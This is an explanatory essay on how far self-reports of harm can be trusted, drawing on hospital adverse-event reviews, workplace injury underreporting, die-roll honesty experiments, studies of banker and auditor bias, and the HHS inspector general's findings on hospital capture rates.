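# How reliable are reports of harm from the people and companies who caused it?

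## What a self-report of harm is and how its reliability is measured

Surgeons clear narrowed neck arteries to prevent strokes, but the operation sometimes causes one. In *A systematic review of the risks of stroke and death*, Rothwell, Slattery and Warlow found that 7.7% of patients had a stroke or died in studies where a neurologist examined them after surgery, compared with 2.3% in studies whose only author was from a surgery department.

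A self-report of harm is an account of harm by the person or organisation whose conduct or product may have caused it. Surgeons report their complications, drug companies report side effects in their trials, employers report injuries at work, and AI developers report their models' dangers and incidents. Outsiders depend on these reports because often only the reporter was there or has the data. The reporter usually also has a stake, meaning something to gain or lose from what the report says, such as money, reputation, legal liability, a licence or self-respect.

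Checking a self-report requires an independent measure, meaning a count or assessment of the same harm by someone with no stake in the result. For example, outside nurses and doctors can review a sample of a hospital's patient records. The capture rate is the share of harms in the independent measure that also appear in the self-report. If the reviewers find 50 harms and the hospital's own reports include 20 of them, the capture rate is 40%.

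Reported harms have to be matched one by one to the harms found independently, because comparing totals can be badly misleading. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, did this matching for 14 Dutch hospitals. Reviewers had found 498 harms in 5,375 patient records, and staff had filed 353 incident reports about patients in the same sample. When the researchers compared dates and descriptions, they found only 10 of the 498 harms in a staff report, a capture rate of 2%. Comparing the totals alone would have suggested a rate of about 70%. The other reports were about other things, often departures from procedure.

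### The five reporting steps

Before a harm reaches a reader, somebody has to notice it, judge it to be harm, record it, pass the record on and describe it accurately. Researchers on workplace injuries have long used models of this process. *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) adapted an Australian model of "filters" to the United States. A worker must perceive an injury, connect it with the job, decide that reporting is worthwhile and tell a supervisor. The supervisor must believe the worker and enter the injury in a log, and the national survey must sample that log. Cases drop out at each step, and those that remain tend to be more severe. In one study the paper cites, more than 85% of 98 employees at several industrial sites had a work-related illness or injury, and fewer than 5% had officially reported one.

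The arithmetic is simple multiplication. Take an invented hospital where 100 patients come to harm:

| Step | Harms left | Share of the previous line |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | 100 | |
| Staff notice it | 80 | 80% |
| Staff judge it to be harm | 60 | 75% |
| Staff record it | 48 | 80% |
| The hospital passes it on | 24 | 50% |

The capture rate is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.24, or 24%. Each percentage is a share of what survived the step before, so a system can look respectable at every point and still lose a lot: four steps at 90% each give a capture rate of 66%. The table also shows where effort would pay. If the invented hospital noticed every harm and changed nothing else, its capture rate would rise from 24% to 30%. If it passed on everything it recorded, the rate would double to 48%. (The 30% is generous. Harms that staff overlook are probably milder than the rest, and so more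 likely to drop out later.)

The last step is accuracy, which affects how useful the reports are but not how many there are. If 18 of the 24 reports describe the harm correctly, readers get usable reports of 18% of all harms.

Many harms can go unreported at these later steps. The inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals had reported 5 of 15 recorded harms that they were required to report to federal or state authorities (*Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*). As for accuracy, *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis*, a study of a Scottish teaching hospital, found vital information missing from 31 of 81 reports of the most serious surgical incidents. Staff had also graded 19 of the 81 as more serious than the criteria allowed, so errors do not always make the reporter look better.

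Epidemiologists work backwards from reported infections to estimate the true number. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an illustration in which 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms see a doctor, and doctors report 55% of those cases. About 30% of infections are therefore reported, so there are roughly 3.4 infections for each one reported. This multiplier may not apply to another disease or country. When Gibbons and colleagues compared published multipliers for two common gut infections, they found differences between the diseases and between countries.

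### Oversight, bias and concealment

A capture rate of 24% doesn't show why the other 76 of every 100 harms went unreported. The reporter may not have seen them, may have seen them but sincerely thought they did not count, or may have hidden them. A remedy for one of these causes can be useless for another.

People can fail to report harm because they did not notice it. Azaroff and colleagues cite a study of 14 Massachusetts patients whose asthma came from their work. Doctors had asked two of them about their jobs and had not noted a link with work for any of the 14. Fines for dishonesty would have changed nothing here, because people cannot disclose what they have not noticed. Routine questions, training, tests and longer follow-up of patients would have helped doctors detect the link.

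*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment that produced sincere bias. The 112 participants worked in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a company, and an agent for each. Everyone read the same material about the company. The agents advised their clients and also gave the experimenters a private valuation, earning a bonus if it came close to the figure set by a panel of experts. The experts valued the company at $14 million, while sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents knew that their role had swayed them somewhat, but sellers' agents put the effect at less than $1 million. The size of the bias is a poor guide to other settings, because the bonus was only a few dollars and the participants were not professionals. The more important result is that the bias persisted in valuations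 the clients would never see, where deliberately skewing the figure could only cost the agent money.

Penalties for lying do not deter people who believe what they write. It works better to have someone else make the judgement, or to leave less room for it. Medical trials do this by blinding, which means that the person who assesses a patient does not know which treatment the patient had. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, unblinded assessment made odds ratios for subjective yes-or-no outcomes about 36% more favourable to the treatment, though with a wide margin of error. The difference disappeared in analyses that combined objective and subjective outcomes, as one would expect if the bias works through judgement. *The impact of blinding on trial results* reaches a similar conclusion from comparisons within the same trials, with moderate certainty.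 Both reviews concern benefits, but an assessor who hopes a treatment works has the same reason to see fewer harms.

A shared definition of harm also leaves less room for judgement. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, staff at US hospitals did not consider 46% of the harms missing from their systems to be harm. The inspector general's own summary, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, attributes much of the underreporting to narrow definitions and recommends common ones. The figures cannot show whether a hospital defined harm narrowly out of habit or because it was convenient.

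People who conceal a harm have already noticed it and judged it correctly, so training and better instruments won't make their reports more accurate. Azaroff and colleagues report that in 1987 the US National Academy of Sciences found several of the country's largest corporations wilfully under-recording injuries, partly to avoid inspections and partly because plants competed for low injury rates. Managers at a factory making baseball caps cut their total by folding new injuries into the reports of old ones. Concealment can be reduced by raising the chance of detection, for instance through backchecks (unannounced repeat measurements that test whether a report was true), or by lowering the penalty for telling the truth.

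Punishing the harm itself can reduce reporting, since it gives people more reason to hide what happened. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) found fewer reports at English hospitals whose staff said the hospital punished people involved in incidents. The correlation was weak (−0.18) and could have other explanations, but *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* also lists punitive workplaces as a major deterrent to reporting.

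These failures are sometimes hard to tell apart. An organisation that would rather not know about harm can choose not to look for it, and then it has nothing to conceal. Some US employers treat injured workers on site and record it as first aid, which keeps the injury out of the log without a false entry.

### What a rising count means

In another invented example, hospital A causes 100 harms in a year and reports 60, while hospital B causes 200 and reports 40. Someone who used these reports to decide where to send patients would choose B, even though it causes twice as many harms and reports only a fifth of them.

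The number of reports equals the number of harms multiplied by the capture rate, so a reader who sees only the reports cannot work out either one. If a hospital causes 100 harms every year and its capture rate rises from 40% to 60%, its reports rise from 40 to 60 even though its patients are as safe as before. NHS England writes in *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* that recorded safety events have risen year on year, which probably reflects a better recording culture and does not necessarily mean that care has become less safe.

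Howell and colleagues tested whether reporting rates were related to safety across English hospital trusts. In 2011, the correlation between a trust's reporting rate and its adjusted death rate was −0.01, effectively zero. Trusts whose staff said that management encouraged reporting reported somewhat more (a correlation of 0.26). Death rates are a crude measure of safety because most incidents kill nobody, so reporting rates may still contain some information about danger. But the lack of correlation is a good reason to follow the researchers' advice not to judge hospitals by their reporting rates.

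The severity of the new reports is a rough clue to whether harm or candour has increased. Severe harms are the most likely to be reported anyway, so when candour improves, most of the extra reports should concern minor harms. A rise in reported deaths is more worrying because it is more likely to reflect a real increase in harm.

### A gap and its cause

Reports of harm can fall far short of an independent measure even when the reporter has little to lose, so the reporter's stake doesn't explain every gap. Doctors who report Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia that people catch from bacteria in water droplets, have seldom caused it and have hardly any motive to stay silent. Yet *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* (Fastl, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2020) estimated that Belgium had 2,674 cases in 2017, of which the surveillance systems had picked up 280, or about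 10%. Cases were missed because patients stayed at home, doctors did not order the test, the test missed the infection, or the paperwork was never sent.

A low capture rate among people with a stake may be mostly the ordinary underreporting that occurs even among people without one. Differences in skill can also make reports differ. Even in the neck-artery figures, a neurologist may recognise small strokes that a surgeon overlooks.

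Showing that the stake causes the gap requires a comparison in which only the stake changes. Moore and colleagues ran one with 139 auditors from a large accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. All judged the same five accounting problems, each chosen because the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those told the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. Since the cases were identical, neither the difficulty of the accounts nor the quality of the companies can explain the difference.

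The evidence is modest. The effect was only just statistically significant, and a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, pointed in the same direction but was not significant. But the cases were hypothetical, nobody's income was at risk, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", all of which would tend to shrink an effect. Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent to this experiment is a change in pay or law that affects what some reporters stand to gain or lose but doesn't affect similar reporters.

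Such a comparison also shows how much of a reporting gap the stake explains. If removing the stake raised the invented hospital's count from 24 reported harms out of 100 to 40, the stake would account for 16 of the 76 unreported harms. The other 60 would go unreported even without the stake, so no reform of incentives would get them reported.

### Errors in the independent measure

The independent measure is never perfectly accurate, although these comparisons treat it as the truth. Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues (2013), in *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, gave the same 350 Swedish patient records to two expert teams, each using a standard method. Working separately, one team found 151 of the 160 harms on the final list and the other found 99. The second team knew less about orthopaedics, the specialty involved, and its method allowed 20 minutes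 for the first reading of each record. After each team's doctors reviewed the harms that only the other team had found, the totals were 155 and 137, so some disagreement remained. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that studies finding an undercount in the official US survey of workplace injuries generally find that the other sources miss cases too.

A method called capture-recapture can estimate the total number of harms from two incomplete lists. Suppose one list has 60 harms, a second has 50, and 30 appear on both. The second list then includes half of the harms on the first. If it also includes half of all other harms, the true total is 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100, although the two lists contain only 80 different harms. Fastl and colleagues used a version with three sources to estimate how many diagnosed cases went unreported. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a harm's chance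 of being on the other. Severe harms tend to appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

Capture rates have the same problem. Outside reviewers rely on notes written by hospital staff, so they often miss harms that the staff didn't notice. In the invented hospital, if reviewers found only the 80 harms that staff noticed, they would calculate a capture rate of 24 out of 80, or 30%, when the true rate is 24%.

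## Experiments on honesty when a false report pays

Even the best independent measures of harm in hospitals and factories miss some cases, so nobody knows the true total. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by asking people to report the results of private die rolls or coin flips. They can't see any one person's result, but they know what a large group of honest people would report, so they can measure lying by comparing that with the actual reports.

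### The die-roll task

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, designed the version that many later researchers have copied. Students in Zurich rolled a die in private, with no experimenter in the room, and typed in the result of their first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs (about 80 US cents each), and a report of 6 earned nothing. The experimenters encouraged the students to roll again, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so that the die left on the desk would not reveal the first roll.

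These are the reports of the 389 students who did the basic task and had never taken part before:

| Francs claimed | Expected if all are honest | Students who claimed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 65 | 25 |
| 1 | about 65 | 28 |
| 2 | about 65 | 45 |
| 3 | about 65 | 49 |
| 4 | about 65 | 106 |
| 5 | about 65 | 136 |

If nobody lied to earn less, all 25 students who claimed nothing told the truth. Honest people roll a 6, which paid nothing, one time in six, so about 150 students, or 39% of the group, would have been honest. Five francs was claimed by 136 students, 71 more than the 65 expected by chance. People who always claim the maximum really do roll a 5 one time in six, so the excess includes only five-sixths of them. Their full number is therefore at most 71 × 6/5, or about 85 students (22%).

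The 39% is based on just 25 people, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 24% to 53%. A second method gives a similar estimate. Among the students who came back for another session, 25 claimed three francs or less the second time, and their claims from the first session had been spread almost as evenly as fair rolls. From this, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that at least 35% of the returning students were honest. The others became bolder, raising the share of returning students who claimed four or five francs from 52% to 77%.

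The surplus of fours is perhaps the oddest result, because these students lied but claimed a franc less than they could have. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi think that they wanted to disguise the lie, from others or from themselves. Modesty can explain only a small part of the restraint, since 29 of 34 other students took the full five francs when they could choose a payment without rolling a die. Anyone who checks reports for dishonesty by looking only for perfect records will miss liars of this kind.

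Tripling the payments made no significant difference. Neither did giving another student whatever the reporter left unclaimed, or making it impossible to link a report to a person. The groups in these tests had only about 80 to 140 students each, so modest effects could have gone unnoticed.

### Ninety studies together

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies that used dice rolls, coin tosses or similar draws, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. Just over half of the participants were students, and the rest included children, bankers and nuns.

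Reports from tasks with different payments can be compared on a common scale, where 0 is what an honest group would earn on average and 1 is what a group would earn if everybody claimed the maximum. The average report was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For example, if the top payment is $1 and an honest group would average 50 cents, people take home about 62 cents on average.

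Larger sums hardly changed this. The most a liar could gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and an extra dollar moved the average by less than 0.01 in either direction. Across the 90 studies, people who reported many times made lower claims, the opposite of what happened in Zurich.

Applying the 0.234 to surgeons or drug companies would be a mistake. Abeler and colleagues warn against relying on the exact value, and they point out that participants in these tasks cannot decline to report and must give a single number. A participant who wants more money must therefore state something false. People who report harm can usually leave something out or describe it vaguely, and many will be more comfortable doing that than lying.

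### Being honest and looking honest

Abeler and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation for why people hold back from lying when nobody can catch them: lying is unpleasant in itself, people want others to think them honest, or people copy what they believe others do. All three often lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers ran new experiments with 1,610 students in Nottingham and Oxford to distinguish between the explanations.

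In one experiment, students drew a chip marked 4 or 10 from an envelope and received the number they reported in pounds. Tens made up 10% of the chips for one group and 60% for the other. Abeler and colleagues chose the group sizes so that about 131 students in each should have drawn a four. Only 80 reported a four when tens were rare, and only 43 did so when tens were common. By this estimate, the share of unlucky students who lied rose from 39% to 67%. If people minded only the lie itself, the mix of chips should have made no difference. But a claim of £10 arouses less suspicion when most people really have drawn a ten, which matters to people who want to look honest.

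Another experiment changed students' beliefs about how many earlier participants had claimed the £10. One group thought 41% had, and the other thought 62%. The second group claimed the £10 slightly less often (49% against 55%), but chance could easily explain the difference. Although the experiment could not have detected small effects, its result is evidence against the idea that people mostly copy one another.

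In a third experiment, students saw their draw on a computer and were meant to take the matching number of £1 coins from an envelope. The experimenter could later compare the coins left on each desk with the draw, but did not know who had sat there. These students claimed much less than a group whose draws nobody else could see. This is encouraging for backchecks, because the students risked neither a penalty nor being named.

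Only explanations that combined a dislike of lying with a wish to look honest fitted all the results. Abeler and colleagues give a simple version, in which a person chooses the report r that maximises

r − c − θ × Λ(r)

where c is a fixed cost that applies only if the report is false, θ is how much the person cares about looking honest, and Λ(r) is the share of liars among everyone who makes that report. They set c at 3 and let θ vary evenly between 0 and 12.

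In a game that pays the number reported, from 1 to 6, a person who rolls a 1 gains 5 by claiming 6, minus 3 for the lie and minus 0.37θ because 37% of the people who claim 6 are lying. Claiming 5 gains 4, minus 3 for the lie and minus 0.15θ because 15% of the people who claim 5 are lying. People with θ below about 4.5 do best by claiming 6, those between 4.5 and 6.7 by claiming 5, and those above 6.7 by admitting to the 1. These groups make up 38%, 18% and 44% of the people who roll a 1. The model therefore produces partial lies like those of the Zurich students without any special assumption. The researchers chose its numbers to match die-roll data, so the good fit to that data is weak evidence for the model, but the same numbers also produce more lying when high draws are common.

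Reports of rare harms resemble the envelope with many tens. If most surgeons have no serious complications in a given month, a false report of none looks ordinary, so the wish to look honest does little to prevent it.

### Judging one's own case

The result of a die roll is unambiguous, but deciding whether a drug caused a headache takes judgement, which leaves room for sincere bias.

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe a series of experiments in which pairs of participants read the file of a real Texas lawsuit. An injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One participant played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for coming close. Those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 more than those playing the driver. Like the agents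 who valued a company in Moore and colleagues' study, they were biased even though they had a reason to be accurate.

Other pairs read the same file before learning which side they were on. Their guesses differed by only about $7,000, and 6% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% of those who knew their side first. Much of the bias therefore seems to arise while people are reading the evidence, when those who already have a side give more weight to whatever helps it. If that also holds for reports of harm, a reviewer who joins a company after the fact-finding is over may be less biased than one who was an employee during it.

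Warning people about the bias did not help much, as they tended to expect it from their opponent rather than from themselves. Making participants list the weaknesses of their own case did help, and in a later experiment it cut failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. The stakes were small and each experiment involved only a few dozen pairs, so the exact effect sizes deserve little weight. But Moore and colleagues found that auditors were more lenient towards a company that had supposedly hired them, which suggests that professional training does not remove the problem.

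### Bankers thinking about work

In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal tested whether a workplace can make people less honest. They randomly split 128 employees of a large international bank into two groups. One group answered seven questions about their job, such as which bank employed them. The other answered questions on other topics, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but people were paid only if their winnings at least matched those of a randomly chosen participant in a pilot study.

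The 67 bankers who had been thinking about television reported wins on 51.6% of tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reports. The 61 who had been thinking about work reported 58.2%. The extra 8.2 points mean that this group reported about 16% of its losing tosses as wins. The researchers estimate that 26% of the group cheated. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.033). Questions about their jobs had no significant effect on 133 people from other industries, and questions about banking had none on 222 students.

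Collins (2022), in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, points out that people from other industries reported 59.8% wins after the leisure questions and 55.8% after the job questions. Bankers asked about their jobs were therefore about as honest as everybody else, and the unusual group was the bankers asked about leisure. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, suggests that the experiment's design could have produced the effect, with bankers behaving as their profession requires. Collins takes this to refer to the contest for the winnings, since weighing risks against rewards is part of a banker's job.

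Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. The job questions had no significant effect in either place. Among the Asia Pacific bankers who didn't know of this kind of research, those who had thought about work reported an average of 5.3 wins in ten and the others 5.2. In the original study the averages were about 5.8 and 5.2. Both Asia Pacific groups reported more wins than a fair coin would give, so some of these bankers were cheating.

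The repeat differed from the original study. The top prize was about $140 instead of $200, and because of an error, bankers had to beat a colleague's total to be paid, whereas a tie had been enough before. A word puzzle meant to check that the job questions had made people think about banking also failed in the Middle East. Of the 71 bankers who had answered the job questions, 47 completed "_ _ o c k" as "clock" and two as "stock".

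Cohn and colleagues replied that the new study could not overturn theirs. According to *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019), they argued that banks with a history of misconduct had probably stayed out of the new study, whereas their own bank had been involved in several prominent legal disputes. Their bank also traded and managed investments, while the new participants worked in commercial banking. They added that they had never meant to accuse all banks. University of Zurich (2014) had said the same in its summary of the original study, but the paper itself drew conclusions about "the prevailing business culture in the banking industry". Their objection that many participants had heard of the first study is weaker. About 30% of the Asia Pacific bankers knew of such research, and the job questions made no significant difference to them either.

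The evidence that a reminder of work makes bankers dishonest is thin. One experiment with 128 people found this effect, but a much larger one did not. *Bad bankers no more?* (Huber and Huber, 2020) tested 415 financial professionals in a different task and, by Collins's account, found that they were more honest when the setting was financial. These results don't rule out that a particular bank's culture makes its staff dishonest, because answering seven questions about a job is very different from spending years in it.

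The difficulty of recruiting banks for the coin-toss experiment may matter more for judging self-reports than the results do. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Many of the institutions were worried about unfavourable findings. If organisations that expect a bad result can refuse to be measured, those that volunteer will look better than the industry as a whole.

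### Cheating in the laboratory and outside it

Lying about a coin toss for $20 is very different from falsifying an injury log, so it matters whether people who cheat in these experiments also cheat elsewhere. Abeler and colleagues cite six studies in which cheating on such tasks correlates with cheating in other settings. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval gave such tasks to public transport passengers in France and found that dishonesty in them was related to fare dodging. Fare dodgers whom inspectors had just fined were more honest than other fare dodgers, though not in every version. Hanna and Wang had government nurses in India roll a die many times and report the results, so that they could identify individuals with implausible luck. The nurses with the most suspicious reports were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. Potters and Stoop deliberately overpaid students after an experiment,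 and those who had cheated in it were less likely to mention the mistake.

These results make the tasks more credible as a test of character. They are less useful for predicting the effect of changing the rules, because they compare people under the same rules. A hospital could learn from them that its least honest employees would probably also cheat in a dice task, but not how many complications those employees leave out of their reports or whether a smaller penalty would lead them to report more.

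### Paying psychologists to admit bad practice

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked academic psychologists in the United States whether they had ever used each of ten dubious research practices, which they had reason to hide. 2,155 replied. For some respondents, more truthful answers, as measured by a scoring rule Prelec had invented, led to a larger donation to a charity of their choice. The rest had no such incentive.

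Nobody could check the answers, so the rule scores them without using the truth. Respondents answer yes or no and also estimate how many of their colleagues will say yes. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% admit to a practice and the typical prediction was 20%. "Yes" then scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41, and "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. Respondents also get a bonus for accurate predictions.

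This rewards honesty because people treat their own behaviour as evidence about others. Psychologists who have dropped an inconvenient result tend to think the practice more common than their colleagues do. They should therefore expect their colleagues to underestimate it, and expect "yes" to score well. The logic only works if everyone else is truthful too, and few respondents can have worked it through. Most of them probably just believed the researchers' assurance that honesty would be rewarded.

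| Practice | Admitted without the incentive | Admitted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early because the result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Admissions rose most for the practices that psychologists found hardest to defend, as one would expect if shame had kept people from admitting to them. Because the researchers varied only the incentive, the survey is a rare case that shows how a stake affects real confessions. If the higher figure of 22.5% is right, the ordinary survey, at 15.6%, picked up about 69% of those who had stopped collecting data early. Even the higher figure may be too low, because a donation to charity is a weak reason to confess to fraud.

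Fiedler and Schwarz objected in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited* (2016) that the survey had asked whether people had *ever* done these things, but readers took the answers to show how common the practices were. They also found some questions ambiguous, since there can be good reasons to leave out a measure. In their own survey of German psychologists, they also asked how often people had repeated each practice, and multiplied that rate by the share of people who had ever done it. If half of all researchers have done something once in every ten studies, it affects 5% of studies. Their estimates were far lower. The objection is fair with regard to prevalence, but it doesn't undermine the finding about the incentive, because both groups of Americans had answered the same questions.

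### A retracted study of honest reporting

Some research on honesty has itself relied on fabricated data. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people could be made more truthful by a simple change, signing a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of the bottom. Their best evidence came from a car insurer, whose customers had apparently reported more miles, and so risked higher premiums, when they signed first. In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues reported that the effect had failed to appear in six new experiments. A year later the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper. Much like the die-roll experimenters, the bloggers had examined the distribution of the reported numbers. The customers' mileages were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 and stopped there, a pattern that real driving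 would not produce.

Ordinary failures to replicate are much more common than fraud. According to Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of research, Tyner and colleagues reported in 2026 that only about half of originally significant claims held up when retested. That figure isn't specific to honesty research, but it is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that any single experiment would replicate, including the ones on bankers and auditors. The die-roll results are much more likely to hold up. In almost every six-outcome experiment that Abeler and colleagues collected, people claimed the second-highest payment more often than chance allows, as the students in Zurich did.

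## Hospitals recording harm to their patients

A patient who becomes confused after an operation may be reacting to the painkillers or may just be ill, so hospital staff can't always tell whether they have done harm. In July 2025 the US health department's inspector general's office (HHS OIG) published a study of what share of patient harms hospitals record.

### How the reviewers found harm

*Adverse Events in Hospitals* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022), an earlier review, identified the harms. The office randomly sampled patients discharged from hospital in October 2018 who were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. After exclusions, the sample had 770 patients with 834 hospital stays.

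Nurses searched each record for clues such as a fall, very low blood sugar or a transfer to intensive care, and a second reviewer rechecked the records in which they found nothing. These checks flagged 244 stays as suspicious. Another 149 went to physicians automatically because the patient had returned to hospital within 30 days. The physicians read the full records of all 393 stays and found 299 harms. They discussed the difficult cases as a group, including every harm that contributed to a death.

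The physicians counted as harm any bad outcome that needed treatment and was caused by medical care, or by a failure to provide it, rather than by the patient's illness. Nobody had to be at fault, and the physicians judged 56% of the harms unpreventable. Most of the harms were temporary. The physicians counted a diabetic patient's dizziness after a large dose of insulin, which was treated with orange juice and glucose tablets, as well as bleeding from blood thinners that killed a patient with lung cancer. A hospital that records only mistakes, or only serious injuries, will have a low capture rate by this standard even if its staff are honest.

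### The capture rate

In 2023 the HHS inspector general asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had captured each harm. According to Fierce Healthcare, 154 hospitals responded, covering 266 of the 299 harms. They had not captured 49% of those 266, and for another 16% the answer was unclear. The inspector general counted 94 captured harms, or 35%.

These percentages appear to be unweighted. Every patient had the same chance of being sampled, so no weighting was needed, and 94 out of 266 is 35%. The other two percentages correspond to about 130 missed harms and 42 unclear ones.

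The capture rate was between 35%, if hospitals captured none of the unclear harms, and 51%, if they captured all of them. Including the 33 harms for which hospitals gave no answer widens the range to 31% to 57%, and sampling error adds at least five or six points at either end. The headline that hospitals miss "half" of all harms is therefore close to the best case for them. It would be just as fair to say that hospitals could show they had captured about a third.

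The hospitals supplied these answers, so the capture rate is itself partly self-reported. A hospital might claim to have captured a harm because Medicare requires it to track harms. It might also choose not to disclose a record that could be used against it in court, a possibility the inspector general raised about its own earlier study. Five years had passed since the patients' stays, which probably explains some of the unclear answers.

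Fierce Healthcare also reports that hospitals were no more likely to record severe harms than temporary ones. In such hospitals, the severity of new reports is weak evidence of whether harm or candour has increased.

### Why hospitals missed harms

TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the reasons that hospitals gave. Arranged by reporting step, they look like this:

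| Step | Reason | Share of missed harms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The harm appeared after the patient went home | 4% | 5 |
| Noticing or judging | It was hard to tell apart from the patient's illness | 20% | 26 |
| Judging | Staff did not consider it harm | 46% | 60 |
| Recording | Recording it was not standard practice | 16% | 21 |
| Recording | The hospital's systems should have captured it but didn't | 8% | 10 |

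Only the last reason is a plain admission of failure. In the largest group, staff knew what had happened to the patient but regarded it as a known complication or a side effect of treatment. In the "not standard practice" group, the hospital's own rules left the harm out. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, several hospitals required a record only when a harm led to serious injury or death.

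A shared, broad definition of harm could in principle fix both problems, which together account for 62% of the missed harms, or about 81. Recording these in addition to the 94 captured harms would raise the capture rate from 35% to about 66%. This estimate is optimistic because staff who agree that something is harm may still not record it.

Harms from surgery and other procedures were especially likely to go unrecorded. Hospitals probably missed 73% of them. Becker's Hospital Review says instead that they made up 73% of all missed harms, but this can't be right, because that would be about 95 harms and the physicians found only about 66 from procedures in total. Surgeons may leave these harms unrecorded because they have a personal stake in how their operations turn out, or because they warn patients about many complications in advance and sincerely regard them as part of the treatment.

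Becker's Hospital Review reports that teaching hospitals missed 62% of harms and other hospitals missed 46%. The inspector general suggested that harm might be harder to recognise in teaching hospitals because they provide more complex care.

### What happened to the captured harms

Recording a harm is only useful if somebody acts on it. Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 recorded harms that the inspector general had enough information to follow further, out of 94 recorded in total. Eleven of the investigations led to changes such as staff training or closer monitoring. Hospitals that did not investigate gave much the same reasons as for not recording harms, such as that the harm was a known risk or that nobody could have prevented it. TechTarget reports that hospitals told patients about roughly a third of the harms.

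Very few of the harms became known outside the hospital. Hospitals had reported only five of the 15 captured harms that they had to report. According to HHS OIG, they reported four of the nine harms covered by Medicare's rules, which concern infections, and one of the eight covered by state rules. (Two harms fell under both.) The harms that hospitals failed to report to states included two that contributed to patients' deaths and two that did permanent damage.

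With only 15 cases, sampling error alone means the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The inspector general also counted answers of "don't know" as not reported, which may be unfair to some hospitals. In one of the fatal cases, staff could not confirm whether they had told the state.

But the 15 cases also leave out harms that hospitals should have reported but never captured. Hospitals voluntarily reported another seven harms, so they are known to have reported 12 of the 266 (4.5%) to anyone outside the hospital. This excludes reports to patient safety organisations, which federal law keeps confidential. Hospitals were not legally required to report most of the other harms, because the rules cover few kinds of harm.

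### Has reporting improved since 2012?

The inspector general had done a similar study of patients who left hospital in October 2008. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2012) found that hospitals had captured 40 of 293 harms and missed the other 86%. News coverage of the newer study presented the fall in missed harms from 86% to 49% as progress. The office was more cautious, writing in *Adverse Events* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2025) that hospitals "may have improved".

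The 37-point fall in missed harms exaggerates the change because the older study had no "unclear" category and counted every harm as missed unless the hospital showed it had captured it. Comparing captured harms is fairer. Their share rose from 14% to 35%, a gain of about 22 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the two studies counted different things. The 2012 study counted a harm as captured if it was in an "incident reporting system". Some specialised systems, such as infection logs, qualified, and these accounted for 11 of the 40 captured harms. But 18 of the 34 administrators whom the inspector general interviewed said that their hospitals also looked for harm by reviewing medical records. A harm found that way but never entered in an incident reporting system would probably have counted as missed. The newer study covered incident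 reporting *or other surveillance systems*, so the same harm would have counted as captured.

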